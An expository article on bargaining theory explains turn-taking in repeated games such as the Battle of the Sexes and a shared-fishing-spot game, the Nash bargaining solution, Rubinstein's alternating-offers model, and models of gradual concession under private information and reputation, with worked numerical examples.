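# Bargaining by Alternating Concessions: Turn-Taking in Repeated Games as a Model of Negotiation

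## What does give-and-take bargaining involve?

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement, but prefer different terms, try to reach one. Much of it involves give and take, in which one party yields something now and expects the other to yield in return, either later in the same talks or the next time the two have to decide together. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has models for both kinds of exchange.

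In a simple example, two fishermen share a stretch of water with one good spot and one poor one, and each decides every morning where to fish. A man alone at a spot keeps the whole catch, while two men at the same spot split it. *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2011) opens its analysis with this game, which comes from work by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues on shared natural resources. Suppose the good spot yields 10 and the poor one 7. If both men go to the good spot, they get 5 each and nobody fishes the other. If they separate, they catch 17 between them, but each would rather have the 10 than the 7. Fishermen in Turkey handle this by taking turns at the good spot, and irrigation users in Spain and the Philippines have similarly rotated access to water.

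### The basic terms

The mathematician John Nash gave the problem its standard form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He described a bargaining situation as one in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. The possible benefit gives them a reason to talk, and the choice of how to collaborate gives them something to argue about. His examples were an employer facing a labour union, two nations trading with each other, and a single seller facing a single buyer. He kept to the simpler case in which neither side can affect the other without the other's consent. The fishermen fall outside this case because either can make the other's morning worse by turning up, with or without the other's consent.

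The disagreement point is what each party receives if they reach no agreement. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one party better off without harming the other. Sending both boats to the good spot is inefficient, because if one moved to the poor spot, its owner's payoff would rise from 5 to 7 and the other fisherman's from 5 to 10. Both ways of splitting up are efficient, so efficiency alone can't determine which fisherman gets the good spot.

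A concession is a change to one's proposal or action that makes it better for the other party and usually worse for oneself. A fisherman who rows to the poor spot makes a concession, as does a seller who lowers the asking price.

A single morning's choice is a stage game, and the same two men play a repeated game by facing that choice again and again. A good turn is a round in which a party receives its preferred outcome, and a bad turn is one in which it yields. People usually care somewhat less about later rounds than about the present one. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a catch of 10 tomorrow is worth 9 today.

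An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Separating is an equilibrium of one morning's fishing because the man at the poor spot would drop from 7 to 5 by switching, and the man at the good spot would drop from 10 to 3.5. Subgame perfection is a stricter standard, which requires the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce. Its main use is to rule out bluffs. Someone dividing $100 might threaten to refuse every later offer unless the other side accepts $1 now. But if the other side refuses and offers $2 in return, taking the $2 is better than getting nothing, so the threat is empty.

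### Turns to speak and turns to benefit

Negotiators can alternate in two quite different senses, and the literature uses similar words for both.

In alternating offers, two parties take turns proposing a deal, which the other accepts or rejects. Nobody receives anything until someone accepts, and the agreement then fixes what each gets. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of dividing a sum of money is the best-known version. In turn-taking, the parties receive a payoff in every round and alternate in getting the better one. They may never exchange a word or a proposal. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, make the same distinction between bargaining models, where only the final agreement determines the payoffs, and repeated games, where every period's actions produce payoffs in that period, so the whole history matters.

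A negotiator who improves an offer gives up only a claim until the other side accepts. If the other side rejects the offer, the negotiator has lost no money, but may find it hard to go back to the earlier figure. In a repeated game, a fisherman who takes the poor spot on Monday permanently loses part of that day's catch, and what he gets in return depends on what the other fisherman does on Tuesday. In the standard bargaining models, an accepted offer also binds both sides. Players in a repeated game cannot make binding agreements about their future moves, so only the prospect of further rounds can give the second fisherman a reason to take his turn at the poor spot.

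The sale of a house is close to pure alternating offers. Buyer and seller trade figures, neither benefits until they agree, and they may never meet again. Settling a one-off lawsuit is similar. As examples of turn-taking, Lau and Mui give members of a university department who rotate the chore of sitting on a committee, and soldiers who take turns walking at the head of a dangerous patrol. Political parties that share power by rotation are another example. In these turn-taking cases, the thing at stake comes up repeatedly and is hard to divide on any single occasion.

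Many real negotiations mix the two. When a union and a firm negotiate a new wage, the old contract often stays in force while they talk, so both sides keep earning. The union decides separately whether to reject the firm's latest offer and whether to strike, which means giving up the old wage for a time. Busch and Wen modeled such situations, and their other examples are contract renewals and the integration of two firms. In their model, the parties take turns offering ways to divide a surplus that arrives every period. After each rejection, they play a one-shot game that determines what they earn in that period. Once someone accepts an offer, its terms hold forever.

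*Repeated bargaining*, a model by an economist at the University of Haifa, combines the two in the opposite way. Each period, a new sum arrives and a randomly chosen player proposes how to split it. If the other player accepts, both collect their shares and move on to the next sum. If not, they alternate offers over the disputed sum and lose every new sum that arrives during the dispute. Business partners who stop taking on new work while they fight over an old invoice are in roughly this position.

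### A game that pays 10 and 7

The standard model for studying turn-taking is a game called Battle of the Sexes, named after a dated story about a couple planning an evening out. She prefers the ballet and he prefers a football match, but both would rather go to either event together than go to different ones. Here, if they go together, the person who gets their preferred event receives 10 and the other receives 7. If they end up apart, each receives 0. Each player can insist, by going to their own favourite, or yield, by going to the other's.

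| | He insists | He yields |
|---|---|---|
| She insists | 0, 0 | 10, 7 |
| She yields | 7, 10 | 0, 0 |

Her payoff comes first in each cell. If both insist, she goes to the ballet alone and he goes to the match alone. If both yield, each ends up alone at the event the other likes, which is just as bad.

Suppose they play once and cannot communicate. The game has two equilibria in which one player insists and the other yields, but nothing in the situation indicates which of the two should do which. Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, follow several earlier theorists in taking a third equilibrium as the natural prediction. It is symmetric: both players choose at random, with the same odds. Call the probability of insisting q. A player who insists gets 10 only if the other yields, so insisting earns 10(1 − q) on average. A player who yields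 gets 7 only if the other insists, which earns 7q. If one of these were larger, nobody would leave the choice to chance, so in equilibrium they must be equal:

10(1 − q) = 7q, and therefore q = 10/17, or about 59%.

Each player then earns 7 × 10/17, about 4.1. Both insist about 35% of the time and both yield about 17% of the time, so the couple spends more than half of such evenings apart. A player who always gives way to a partner who always insists earns 7, so even the regular loser in a settled arrangement does better than either player does in an even fight over who wins.

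Real players do about as badly. In experiments, pairs have miscoordinated as often as 60% of the time in one-shot versions of the game, according to *Normative conflict and history dependence*. The predicted failure rate depends on the degree of conflict, θ, which is the payoff from the good turn divided by the payoff from the bad turn. In the 10/7 game, θ is about 1.43. Each player insists with probability θ/(1 + θ), so multiplying all the payoffs by ten would not change the predicted play, but making them more unequal would lead players to insist more often. The equilibrium failure rate is 60% when θ is about 2.6. If the payoffs were 16 and 1, which also total 17, each player would insist 94% of the time and earn less than 1 on average.

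If the couple plays repeatedly and alternates, ballet one week and football the next, they never miss each other. Each averages (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5 per round, slightly more than double the one-shot figure. Lau and Mui note that this is the most each can get in any solution that treats them alike. If they were merely less stubborn, each insisting exactly half the time, independent choices would have their best chance of matching but would still average only 4.25, so nearly all of the gain comes from knowing whose turn it is.

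Discounting makes it slightly better to have the good turn first. With δ = 0.9, the player who does so averages about 8.6 per round after discounting, compared with 8.4 for the other player. This gap is small next to the loss from failing to coordinate, but it is enough for each player to want the other to yield first. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa guessed in 1957 that players who cannot talk would still reach alternation after "some preliminary jockeying".

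A couple can also reach 8.5 each without alternating. If they can talk, they could toss a coin, which gives each of them 8.5 in expectation on a single evening, provided that the loser goes along with the result. If money can change hands, the one who gets 10 can pay the other 1.5, which immediately leaves both with 8.5. Turn-taking is most useful where neither option is available, because the parties cannot communicate or because payment would be inappropriate, as it would be between colleagues deciding who sits on a committee.

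### The Nash bargaining solution

Judging how well two negotiators did requires a standard for what they could reasonably have agreed on, and the most widely used one comes from Nash. He assumed two rational people with equal bargaining skill who know each other's preferences, and he represented those preferences as utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes a person likes more. He then proposed conditions that a sensible agreement should meet. No other available deal should be better for both people. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both should gain equally. If they would pick a deal from a large set, they should still pick it when some of the other deals are removed. And since utility has no natural unit, rescaling one person's numbers should not change the agreement.

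Only one rule satisfies all of these conditions: choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. This product is called the Nash product, and the deal that maximises it is the Nash bargaining solution. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that this deal gives each party a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains adding up to more than 2, since mixing a little of such a deal into the first one would raise the product. The set of deals therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set in which gains of 1 and 1 are the best equal deal. Efficiency and symmetry require that deal in the larger set. It is also available in the original set, so the parties should choose it there too.

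In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without using money. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Given the values Nash assigns, the solution is for Bill to give up everything except the box and Jack everything except the hat. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him and receives things worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. The product of the gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a higher sum (18 instead of 17) but a product of only 56. The rule of maximising the product thus need not maximise the total or equalise the gains. Bill's larger number also does not mean he did better than Jack, because the two men's utilities are on separate scales.

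In the 10/7 game, with a disagreement point of 0 for each player, always going to the same event gives a product of 10 × 7 = 70. Equal alternation gives the highest possible product, 8.5 × 8.5 = 72.25, so the Nash solution here is simple turn-taking. The two differ when one player has a better fallback. Suppose she could earn 2 a round on her own while he still gets 0. The product of their gains over these fallbacks is then largest when she averages 9.5 and he averages 7.5, which they can achieve by going to her preferred event in five rounds out of six.

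## When does it pay to accept the worse outcome now?

In the 10/7 game, the player who yields tonight gets 7 so that the other can have 10, and hopes the other will yield next week. Whether this is sensible depends on how much next week matters to the player and what they would get tonight by refusing.

### What each turn is worth

Let h be the payoff from a good turn and l the payoff from a bad one. Suppose two players alternate and expect to go on doing so forever. Write G for what this prospect is worth to the player who is about to have a good turn, and B for what it is worth to the player who is about to have a bad one. Both are discounted averages per round, which put a weight of 1 − δ on the present round and δ on everything after it, so a steady payoff of 7 is worth exactly 7. A player at a good turn gets h now and will be at a bad turn in the next round, and the reverse holds for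 the other player:

G = (1 − δ)h + δB

B = (1 − δ)l + δG

Substituting the second equation into the first gives G(1 − δ²) = (1 − δ)(h + δl). Since 1 − δ² = (1 − δ)(1 + δ), this simplifies, and B follows in the same way:

G = (h + δl)/(1 + δ)

B = (l + δh)/(1 + δ)

For payoffs of 10 and 7 with δ = 0.9, G is 16.3/1.9, or about 8.58, and B is 16/1.9, or about 8.42. G and B always add up to h + l, so impatience changes only how the players share the total. G exceeds B by (h − l)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is about 0.16 here, whereas the payoffs on a single evening differ by 3. At δ = 0.5, the gap between G and B would be 1.

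A player whose turn it is to accept the worse outcome therefore loses little by yielding, as long as the alternation continues. In the Battle of the Sexes, yielding is better even if the two never play again, because the partner is about to insist, so yielding gives the player 7 and insisting gives 0. Yielding is a concession only compared with the evening the player would have liked best.

### Settling who goes first

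The difficulty in this game is getting started, because each player wants the first good turn and they cannot talk to each other. Lau and Mui propose a strategy that deals with this by trial and error.

In the first round, both players choose at random, and each insists with probability p. They repeat this with the same p until one insists while the other yields. The player who insisted gets the better outcome in that round and yields in the next. From then on, each player copies what the other did in the previous round, so they strictly alternate. If either player breaks the pattern, both return permanently to the random choices of the one-shot game, which are worth about 4.1 per round.

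As in the one-shot game, players will choose at random only if insisting and yielding are equally good. If W is the value of the whole game at the start, a failed round is worth δW, because it pays nothing and leaves the players in the same position one round later. Insisting is therefore worth pδW + (1 − p)G, yielding is worth pB + (1 − p)δW, and in equilibrium both must equal W. For the 10/7 game with δ = 0.9, this gives p ≈ 0.525 and W ≈ 7.72.

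The players insist less often than the 59% of the time they did in the one-shot game, because winning the opening contest pays only slightly more than losing it (8.58 versus 8.42). Each round has almost exactly a 50% chance of settling the order, and on average the couple wastes about one evening before they start to alternate. That delay is the only reason they get 7.72 instead of the 8.5 they could have had by agreeing on an order in advance. The fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, avoid such a contest by drawing lots for their spots.

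Lau and Mui divide the gain over the one-shot game into a part from less aggressive play and a part from being able to keep a coordinated outcome once the players have found one. In the 10/7 game, less aggressive play adds only about 0.1 per round, while keeping a coordinated outcome adds about 3.5. Less aggressive play matters far more when the payoffs are more unequal. With payoffs of 16 and 1, the prospect of alternating cuts the chance of insisting from 94% to 62% and raises each player's payoff from less than 1 to about 7.6, almost as high as in the 10/7 game. Nearly half of that improvement comes from less aggressive play.

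More patient players lose less to the opening contest. If a good turn is worth 1.5 times as much as a bad one, Lau and Mui calculate that players get 66% of the maximum when the discount factor δ is 0.5, 91% when it is 0.9 and 99% when it is 0.99.

In the Battle of the Sexes, the punishment for breaking the pattern makes little difference. Lau and Mui get the same p and W even if a deviation only sends both players back to the opening contest. In Bhaskar's *Breaking the Symmetry* (1997), players can ignore deviations and keep to the schedule, because a player who insists on their preferred outcome out of turn already loses by doing so.

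### Why change every round?

A couple could also take turns by the month, or let whoever wins the first contest choose the event for a year. Once they have settled the order, the length of a turn makes no difference to their combined payoff, which is 17 per round in every case. But it does affect how hard they fight at the beginning. If each turn lasts m rounds, δ to the power m replaces δ in the formulas for G and B, so the gap between going first and going second widens as m grows. Both players then insist more often and take longer to reach an order. Lau and Mui prove that every increase in the length of a turn lowers what the players can expect at the start. For the 10/7 game with δ = 0.9, the equilibrium conditions give these figures:

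| Length of a turn | Chance that a player insists at first | Chance of settling the order in a given round | Expected payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 52.5% | 50% | 7.72 |
| 5 rounds | 62% | 47% | 7.64 |
| Forever | 82% | 29% | 6.85 |

In the last row, whoever wins the first contest keeps the good outcome permanently, and the loser gets 7 in every round from then on. At the start, each player can expect only 6.85, which is less than the loser's 7, because the contest is so wasteful.

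Five-round turns, on the other hand, reduce the payoff by only about 1%. The model also includes no loss from changing over. A department that had to train a new committee member at every meeting would do better with longer turns.

### When yielding is a real sacrifice

With fishing spots worth 10 and 7, a man who expects the other at the good spot does better at the poor one. If the good spot is worth more than twice as much as the poor one, he does better at the good spot even if he has to share it, because half of it is worth more than all of the poor one. Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, study two such cases, with spots worth 98 and 42 in one and 120 and 20 in the other. On any single day, each man earns more at the good spot whatever the other does, but if both go there, they get only 49 each in the first case and 60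 each in the second. The two spots total 140 in both cases, so alternating would give each man an average of 70.

Consider a fisherman whose turn it is to take the poor spot. If he goes to the good one instead, he gets h/2 rather than l, so yielding costs him h/2 − l today. Suppose that breaking the pattern would lead both men to crowd the good spot every day from then on. By yielding, he keeps his claim to have the good spot to himself tomorrow, which is worth h instead of h/2. He faces the same trade-off every second day, so it is enough to check one pair of days. Yielding pays if

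δ × h/2 ≥ h/2 − l, which is the same as δ ≥ 1 − 2l/h.

In the 98/42 game, he gives up 7 today to gain 49 tomorrow, so δ must be at least 1/7. In the 120/20 game, he gives up 40 to gain 60, so δ must be at least 2/3. We can also read δ as the probability that there will be another day. He should then yield in the 98/42 game if there is at least a one in seven chance that the two will fish together again, and in the 120/20 game if the chance is at least two in three. Cason and colleagues gave pairs of students a nine in ten chance of another round, and the students often took turns in both games, though more often in the 98/42 game.

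*Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2003) derives a more general threshold for δ, (t − l)/(h − t), where t is what each player gets if both insist. The numerator is what a player loses by yielding now, and the denominator is what the next good turn adds. In the Battle of the Sexes, t is 0, which is less than l, so a player gains by yielding even now, and any δ is high enough. If t rises while h and l stay the same, the threshold rises too, so people who can live fairly comfortably with their conflict have less reason to yield.

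Lau and Mui show that a milder punishment works for exactly the same values of δ as the threat of crowding the good spot forever. After one day's cheating, the players return to the opening contest and can start alternating again. The less patient they are, the more often they insist in that contest. As δ falls to the threshold, where the harsh punishment is needed to deter cheating, they come to insist all the time, so the mild punishment becomes the harsh one.

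Turn-taking takes longer to start in these games because the first to yield makes a real sacrifice. With δ = 0.9, Lau and Mui's equations imply that each fisherman at first goes to the good spot 72% of the time in the 98/42 game and 90% of the time in the 120/20 game. The opening contest lasts about two and a half days on average in the first game and five and a half in the second. The longer delay does little harm because the men earn 60 on most of the days they wait. At the outset, each can expect about 67 per day in both games.

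### Taking turns in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated, players can also take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates, although most discussions treat steady mutual cooperation as the ideal. If h is the payoff for defecting alone, l the payoff for cooperating alone and s the payoff to each player when both cooperate, taking turns gives a higher average payoff than steady cooperation when h + l > 2s.

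The most common textbook payoffs are 5 for defecting alone, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs, players who take turns defecting alone average 2.5 per round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, by Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, compares two versions of the game in which mutual cooperation gives 0, mutual defection −200 and cooperating alone −300. Steady cooperation is better when defecting alone gives 100, because alternating then averages −100, but alternating is better when defecting alone gives 500, because the average rises to 100.

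In the second version, alternation also takes much less patience to sustain than steady cooperation. Suppose any breach leads to mutual defection from then on. A player who breaks off steady cooperation gains 500 at once and loses 200 in every later round, so cooperation holds only if δ is at least 5/7. With alternation, a player at a bad turn loses 100 by cooperating but gains 700 in the next round, so a δ of 1/7 is enough. Players now get the large payoff that tempts them to abandon steady cooperation by waiting their turn. The player who has the bad turn first prefers alternation to steady cooperation only if δ is above 0.6, but anyone patient enough to sustain steady cooperation meets that condition.

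Payoffs like these arise when one person's effort nearly does the job and a second person's effort adds too little to be worthwhile. Lau and Mui mention a textbook example, building an irrigation project.

### What a known last round does

Suppose the fishermen in the 120/20 game know that the season ends after day 20. On that day, the man due at the poor spot can get 20 there or 60 by crowding the good spot. Yielding can't earn him anything later, so he crowds the good spot. On day 19, the other man is due to yield. He can foresee that both will crowd the good spot on day 20 whatever he does now, so he gains nothing by yielding and crowds it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both men to crowd the good spot all season.

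This argument doesn't depend on the size of the sacrifice. No matter how patient the men are, it also rules out alternation in the 98/42 game, where yielding means giving up only 7.

In the Battle of the Sexes, the player who is due to yield on the last evening gets 7 by yielding and 0 by insisting. That player yields without needing any future reward, so the alternation does not unravel from the last evening backward. Each evening of the alternation is an equilibrium on its own, so a series of them is also an equilibrium, whether or not it has a known end. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) makes this point about a family of games that includes the Battle of the Sexes. In three of its laboratory sessions, pairs knew that they would play exactly 20 rounds. Once one player had insisted while the other yielded, they coordinated in 92% of the remaining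 rounds.

The argument against alternation in the fishing game depends on both men knowing which day is the last and on each trusting the other to reason backward from it to the first. If there is always a nine in ten chance of another day, no day is certain to be the last, and the patience condition applies with δ = 0.9. People who have to make real sacrifices for each other therefore have a reason not to set an end date for their relationship.

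### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem is a general result about endlessly repeated games. If both players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce, as long as each player gets more than he could secure against a partner bent on hurting him. The players follow the pattern because departing from it would bring a punishment that leaves them worse off.

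Alternation meets this standard, but so do many worse arrangements. In the 98/42 game, a fisherman can always secure 49 by going to the good spot. If one man has the good spot on six days out of seven and the other has it on the seventh, they average 90 and 50. Rebelling would leave the second man with 49, so very patient players could keep this up forever. In the 120/20 game, each man can secure 60, so the most one can take is the good spot on three days out of five, which gives him 80 and the other 60. The milder conflict in the 98/42 game allows a more unequal arrangement because the disadvantaged man has more to lose if cooperation breaks down.

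Wasteful patterns can also be equilibria. The fishermen might alternate but crowd the good spot every third day, or even every day. In the Battle of the Sexes, going to the ballet every week is an equilibrium however patient the players are.

The folk theorem therefore shows that turn-taking is possible but gives no reason to expect it. It also doesn't determine who gets the better outcome first, since both orders are equilibria.

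### Reasons to expect alternation

Luce and Raiffa guessed that players would settle on alternation, and said that their guess came from introspection. They thought alternation was the pattern that would occur to both players, which would make it a focal point, an outcome people converge on because each expects the other to think of it. Lau and Mui proved that one-round turns are better than longer ones, which gives the guess some support, but they compared alternation only with other schedules in which all turns have equal length.

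Bhaskar assumes that the players are interchangeable. A sensible rule therefore cannot assign one role to "player 1" and another to "player 2", because neither would know which one he was. The rule can depend only on what each has done so far. Once one player has insisted and the other has yielded, they can swap roles (Bhaskar's "egalitarian" convention) or keep them (his "bourgeois" convention).

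Suppose the couple plays the 10/7 game exactly twice and does not discount the second evening. If they plan to swap roles after a successful first evening, that success leads to 17 in total for each, whoever goes first, so each insists half the time and expects 10.56 over the two evenings. If they plan to keep their roles, the winner will get 20 and the loser 14, so each insists 62% of the time and expects 10.21. Both players can work this out separately before the first evening and conclude that they should swap.

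This reasoning works only because the players' interests conflict. If each player valued the two events equally, swapping and keeping would be equally good, and each player would have to guess which one the other intended. Even a slight difference in the payoffs makes swapping better and removes the need to guess.

Over longer horizons, though, Bhaskar's results do not single out alternation. If the game goes on forever and δ is at most 1/2, the one best convention gives the winner of the opening contest a single good turn and the other player all the rest. At δ = 1/2, this split is fair because the first round counts as much as all later rounds together. If δ is above 1/2, infinitely many conventions make both players' payoffs exactly equal. Simple alternation is not one of them, because it always leaves the player who goes second slightly behind.

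This objection is correct but matters little in practice. In the 10/7 game with δ = 0.9, an exactly equal convention would be worth 7.727 per round at the start, compared with 7.724 for alternation. Exact equality is also hard to achieve. One method gives the good turn in each round to whichever player is behind in discounted payoffs. Lau and Mui list the first twenty rounds of this schedule for δ = 0.8 and δ = 0.9. The two lists differ in the eleventh round, so a couple who disagreed slightly about the discount factor would go to different events in that round.

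Kuzmics and colleagues therefore add simplicity to symmetry and efficiency. They first show that very patient, interchangeable players cannot reach an efficient outcome with unequal shares, at least if the players use the same odds in every round of the opening contest. As in the last row of the table above, players fight longer for a bigger advantage, and patience does not make up for the delay. They then show that the schedule that comes closest to equal shares for all patient players is the Thue–Morse sequence. It starts with one turn for her, and each step adds a copy of everything so far with the two players swapped: her; him; him, her; him, her, her, him; and so on. If the players are patient enough, it is fairer than any schedule that repeats after a fixed number of rounds.

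However, a player following this sequence has to keep count forever, and no machine with a fixed number of internal states can produce it. Alternation takes only three states: the order is not yet settled, it is my turn, or it is your turn. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that no strategy with fewer states can be efficient for patient players. They predict that people will choose simple rotation over the fairer but more complicated sequence.

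Their experiments with students at the California Institute of Technology support the prediction. On a scale from 0 for equal earnings to 1 for one player taking every good turn, pairs averaged 0.05, and they shared the good turns by rotating. After their first success, groups of three coordinated in 34% of rounds if they saw only their own payoffs, compared with 68% if they could also see what the others had chosen. People still need enough information to tell whose turn it is, even though alternation may come to mind easily. The results do not show why the pairs rotated. Most people learn to take turns as children, and students who acted out of habit would have produced the same data as students who reasoned about efficiency and simplicity.

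The symmetry argument does not apply to all the stories used to illustrate it. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that if both players know that one is a man and the other a woman, a rule can assign their roles on that basis. The couple in the Battle of the Sexes are therefore not interchangeable in the sense the argument requires. Seniority or earlier possession of the fishing spot would work equally well. When everyone knows in advance who gets the good outcome, there is no opening contest, and a permanently unequal arrangement wastes nothing. The case for alternation then has to rest on fairness or on the weaker party's power to hold out for better terms, rather than on efficiency.

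## Why would negotiators concede step by step instead of settling at once?

People who take turns over many rounds earn something in every round, but two people negotiating over a single sum get nothing until they agree, so delay hurts them both. They often haggle anyway, each conceding a little at a time. The standard model of alternating offers explains how they should split the money, but not why they would haggle.

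### Rubinstein's model

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed bargaining between two players who take turns proposing how to divide a fixed sum, say $100. They can continue for as long as they want, and each knows how impatient the other is.

Let x be the share that a proposer gets in equilibrium. If she rejects his offer, she becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth δx to her now. An offer of δx therefore leaves her indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and he has no reason to offer more. He keeps the remaining 1 − δx, which must equal x:

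x = 1 − δx, and therefore x = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, he keeps about $52.63 of the $100. She gets $47.37, which is what $52.63 in the next round is worth to her now.

The result doesn't depend on this calculation's assumption that proposers always get the same share. Let M be the most a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and m the least. A responder never accepts less than δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. She always accepts more than δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. These bounds imply that M and m both equal 1/(1 + δ).

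The folk theorem allows a huge range of outcomes in repeated games, but alternating-offers bargaining has only one. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, points out that alternating offers look like a repeated game but formally are not one. Acceptance ends the game, so, as Busch and Wen explain, nobody can punish a player for accepting a low offer.

If the players differ in patience, the more patient one does better. The same reasoning gives the first proposer a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is his discount factor and δ₂ is hers. If his is 0.9 and hers is 0.8, he gets about 0.714. If she goes first, he still gets about 0.643, so his patience matters more than who starts. Rubinstein also shows that if each round costs each player a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the sum, a first proposer with the lower cost gets everything, even if the costs differ by only a cent per round.

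The first proposer has an advantage because the other player loses by waiting a round, so the advantage shrinks as rounds get shorter. At δ = 0.99, the split is $50.25 to $49.75. As the length of a round approaches zero, the split approaches equality, which is the Nash bargaining solution for two people who care only about the money and get nothing if they disagree.

The link to Nash also holds when the players' utilities are not just amounts of money. In equilibrium, each player offers the other δ times the utility that the other would get by proposing. Moving from his proposal to hers therefore multiplies his utility by δ and divides hers by δ, leaving the Nash product unchanged. Because both proposals are efficient and have the same product, they lie on either side of the deal that maximises it. As δ approaches 1, the proposals move closer together and converge to that deal. With unequal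 patience, the limit is a weighted version of the Nash solution. If the discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 apply to a week's delay and the players can exchange offers every minute, the more patient player gets about 68%, regardless of who makes the first offer.

### Turns without concessions

In this model, the negotiators settle on the first offer. The proposer knows exactly what the responder will accept and offers it. How they split the money depends on what would happen in later turns if the responder refused.

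The players also wouldn't move closer if one of them rejected an offer by mistake. If she mistakenly rejected his offer, she would ask for $52.63 in the next round, and if he then made the same mistake, he would ask for $52.63 in the round after that.

The model cannot explain haggling on its own, and economists have proposed several additions. Some explain why agreement takes time but not why the parties approach it in small steps.

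### Not knowing what the other side would accept

A seller has an old bicycle that is worth nothing to her. She knows only that its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. She can name a price now and, if he refuses, a second and final price one round later. If both have a discount factor of δ = 0.9, her best plan is to ask for about $46.50 and then about $42.30. A buyer who values the bicycle at more than about $84.60 accepts the first price, because he would lose more by waiting than he would gain from the lower price. Any other buyer waits, and buys in the second round if he values the bicycle at more than about $42.30.

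The seller lowers her price because she learns something from the buyer's refusal. She would earn more on average, $25 instead of about $23.30, if she could commit to a price of $50 and never lower it. But the buyer knows that once he refuses $50, she will have every reason to ask for less.

The same mechanism may operate in strikes. A union that does not know how profitable a firm is can start with a high wage demand and lower it as the strike goes on. Profitable firms lose more from a stoppage and settle early, so longer strikes should end in lower wages. But this depends on some time passing between offers. In a sale, if the seller can cut her price every minute, even an eager buyer will wait a few minutes for a much lower one, so she has to start low. Economists call this the Coase property. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, note that because of this property,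 the wage offers and the length of the strike both shrink towards zero as the time between offers does.

Other models let each party choose how long to wait before making an offer. An unprofitable firm loses less during a long strike, so its willingness to endure one is credible evidence that it cannot pay much. Once the firm has shown this, the two sides settle in a single step on Rubinstein's terms, so these models predict delay without gradual concessions. Chun and colleagues report that the union would have to be implausibly impatient for such a model to produce strikes of realistic length. They also object that an unprofitable firm could simply show the union its accounts.

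Private information can also prevent worthwhile deals altogether. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. It applies to a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, when these values are independent and neither person can be sure that a deal is worthwhile. Without an outside subsidy, no voluntary procedure can then guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. If both values are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the best such procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least $25 higher than the seller's, which loses 16% of the possible gains.

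The buyer and seller can reach this limit by naming prices at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trading halfway between the two. A seller who values the item at $40 then asks for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48. They fail to agree, although both can work out from the two prices that a deal would have been worthwhile. The procedure requires them to walk away, which real people may not do. But if they keep talking, the theorem still applies, and the delay becomes part of the loss.

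### Pretending to be stubborn

A negotiator may know exactly which deals would benefit the other side and still be unsure whether it will ever give way. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type, who demands a fixed share and accepts nothing less. An ordinary player can imitate this type in the hope that the other player will give in.

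Suppose two players each demand $60 of the $100. Each has a 1% chance of being stubborn and discounts the future by 10% a week. An ordinary player can concede at any time and take the remaining $40, so waiting costs about $4 a week. If the other player concedes first, the one who waited gets $20 more. Waiting is therefore just worth its cost if the other concedes at a rate of 20% a week. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, gives the general formula. If the players demand shares a₁ and a₂, player 1 concedes at the rate

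r₂(1 − a₁)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1),

where r₂ is player 2's rate of impatience.

With both players conceding at this rate, the standoff lasts about two and a half weeks on average. As it continues, each player's estimate of the probability that the other is stubborn rises from 1% to about 7% after ten weeks and 55% after twenty. After 23 weeks, any ordinary player would have given in, so anyone still holding out must be stubborn. Each ordinary player expects to get only $40, the same as by conceding on the first day, and delay uses up the other $20.

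Asking for more can backfire. If player 1 demands $70 instead of $60, he leaves player 2 only $30, so player 2 loses less by waiting. Player 1 then needs to concede at a rate of only 10% a week to keep player 2 waiting, while player 2 concedes at about 13%. Because player 1 is less likely to concede in any given week, holding out is weaker evidence that he is stubborn. In equilibrium, he has to make up for this by conceding at the very start with a probability of about 68%.

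If the chance of being stubborn is one in a million instead of 1%, this probability rises to 97%. Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as stubborn types become rare. If there are also many possible stubborn demands, the players' shares are inversely proportional to their impatience, as in Rubinstein's model with very rapid offers. This result has the advantage over Rubinstein's that it hardly depends on the order of proposals, as long as both sides can make offers often.

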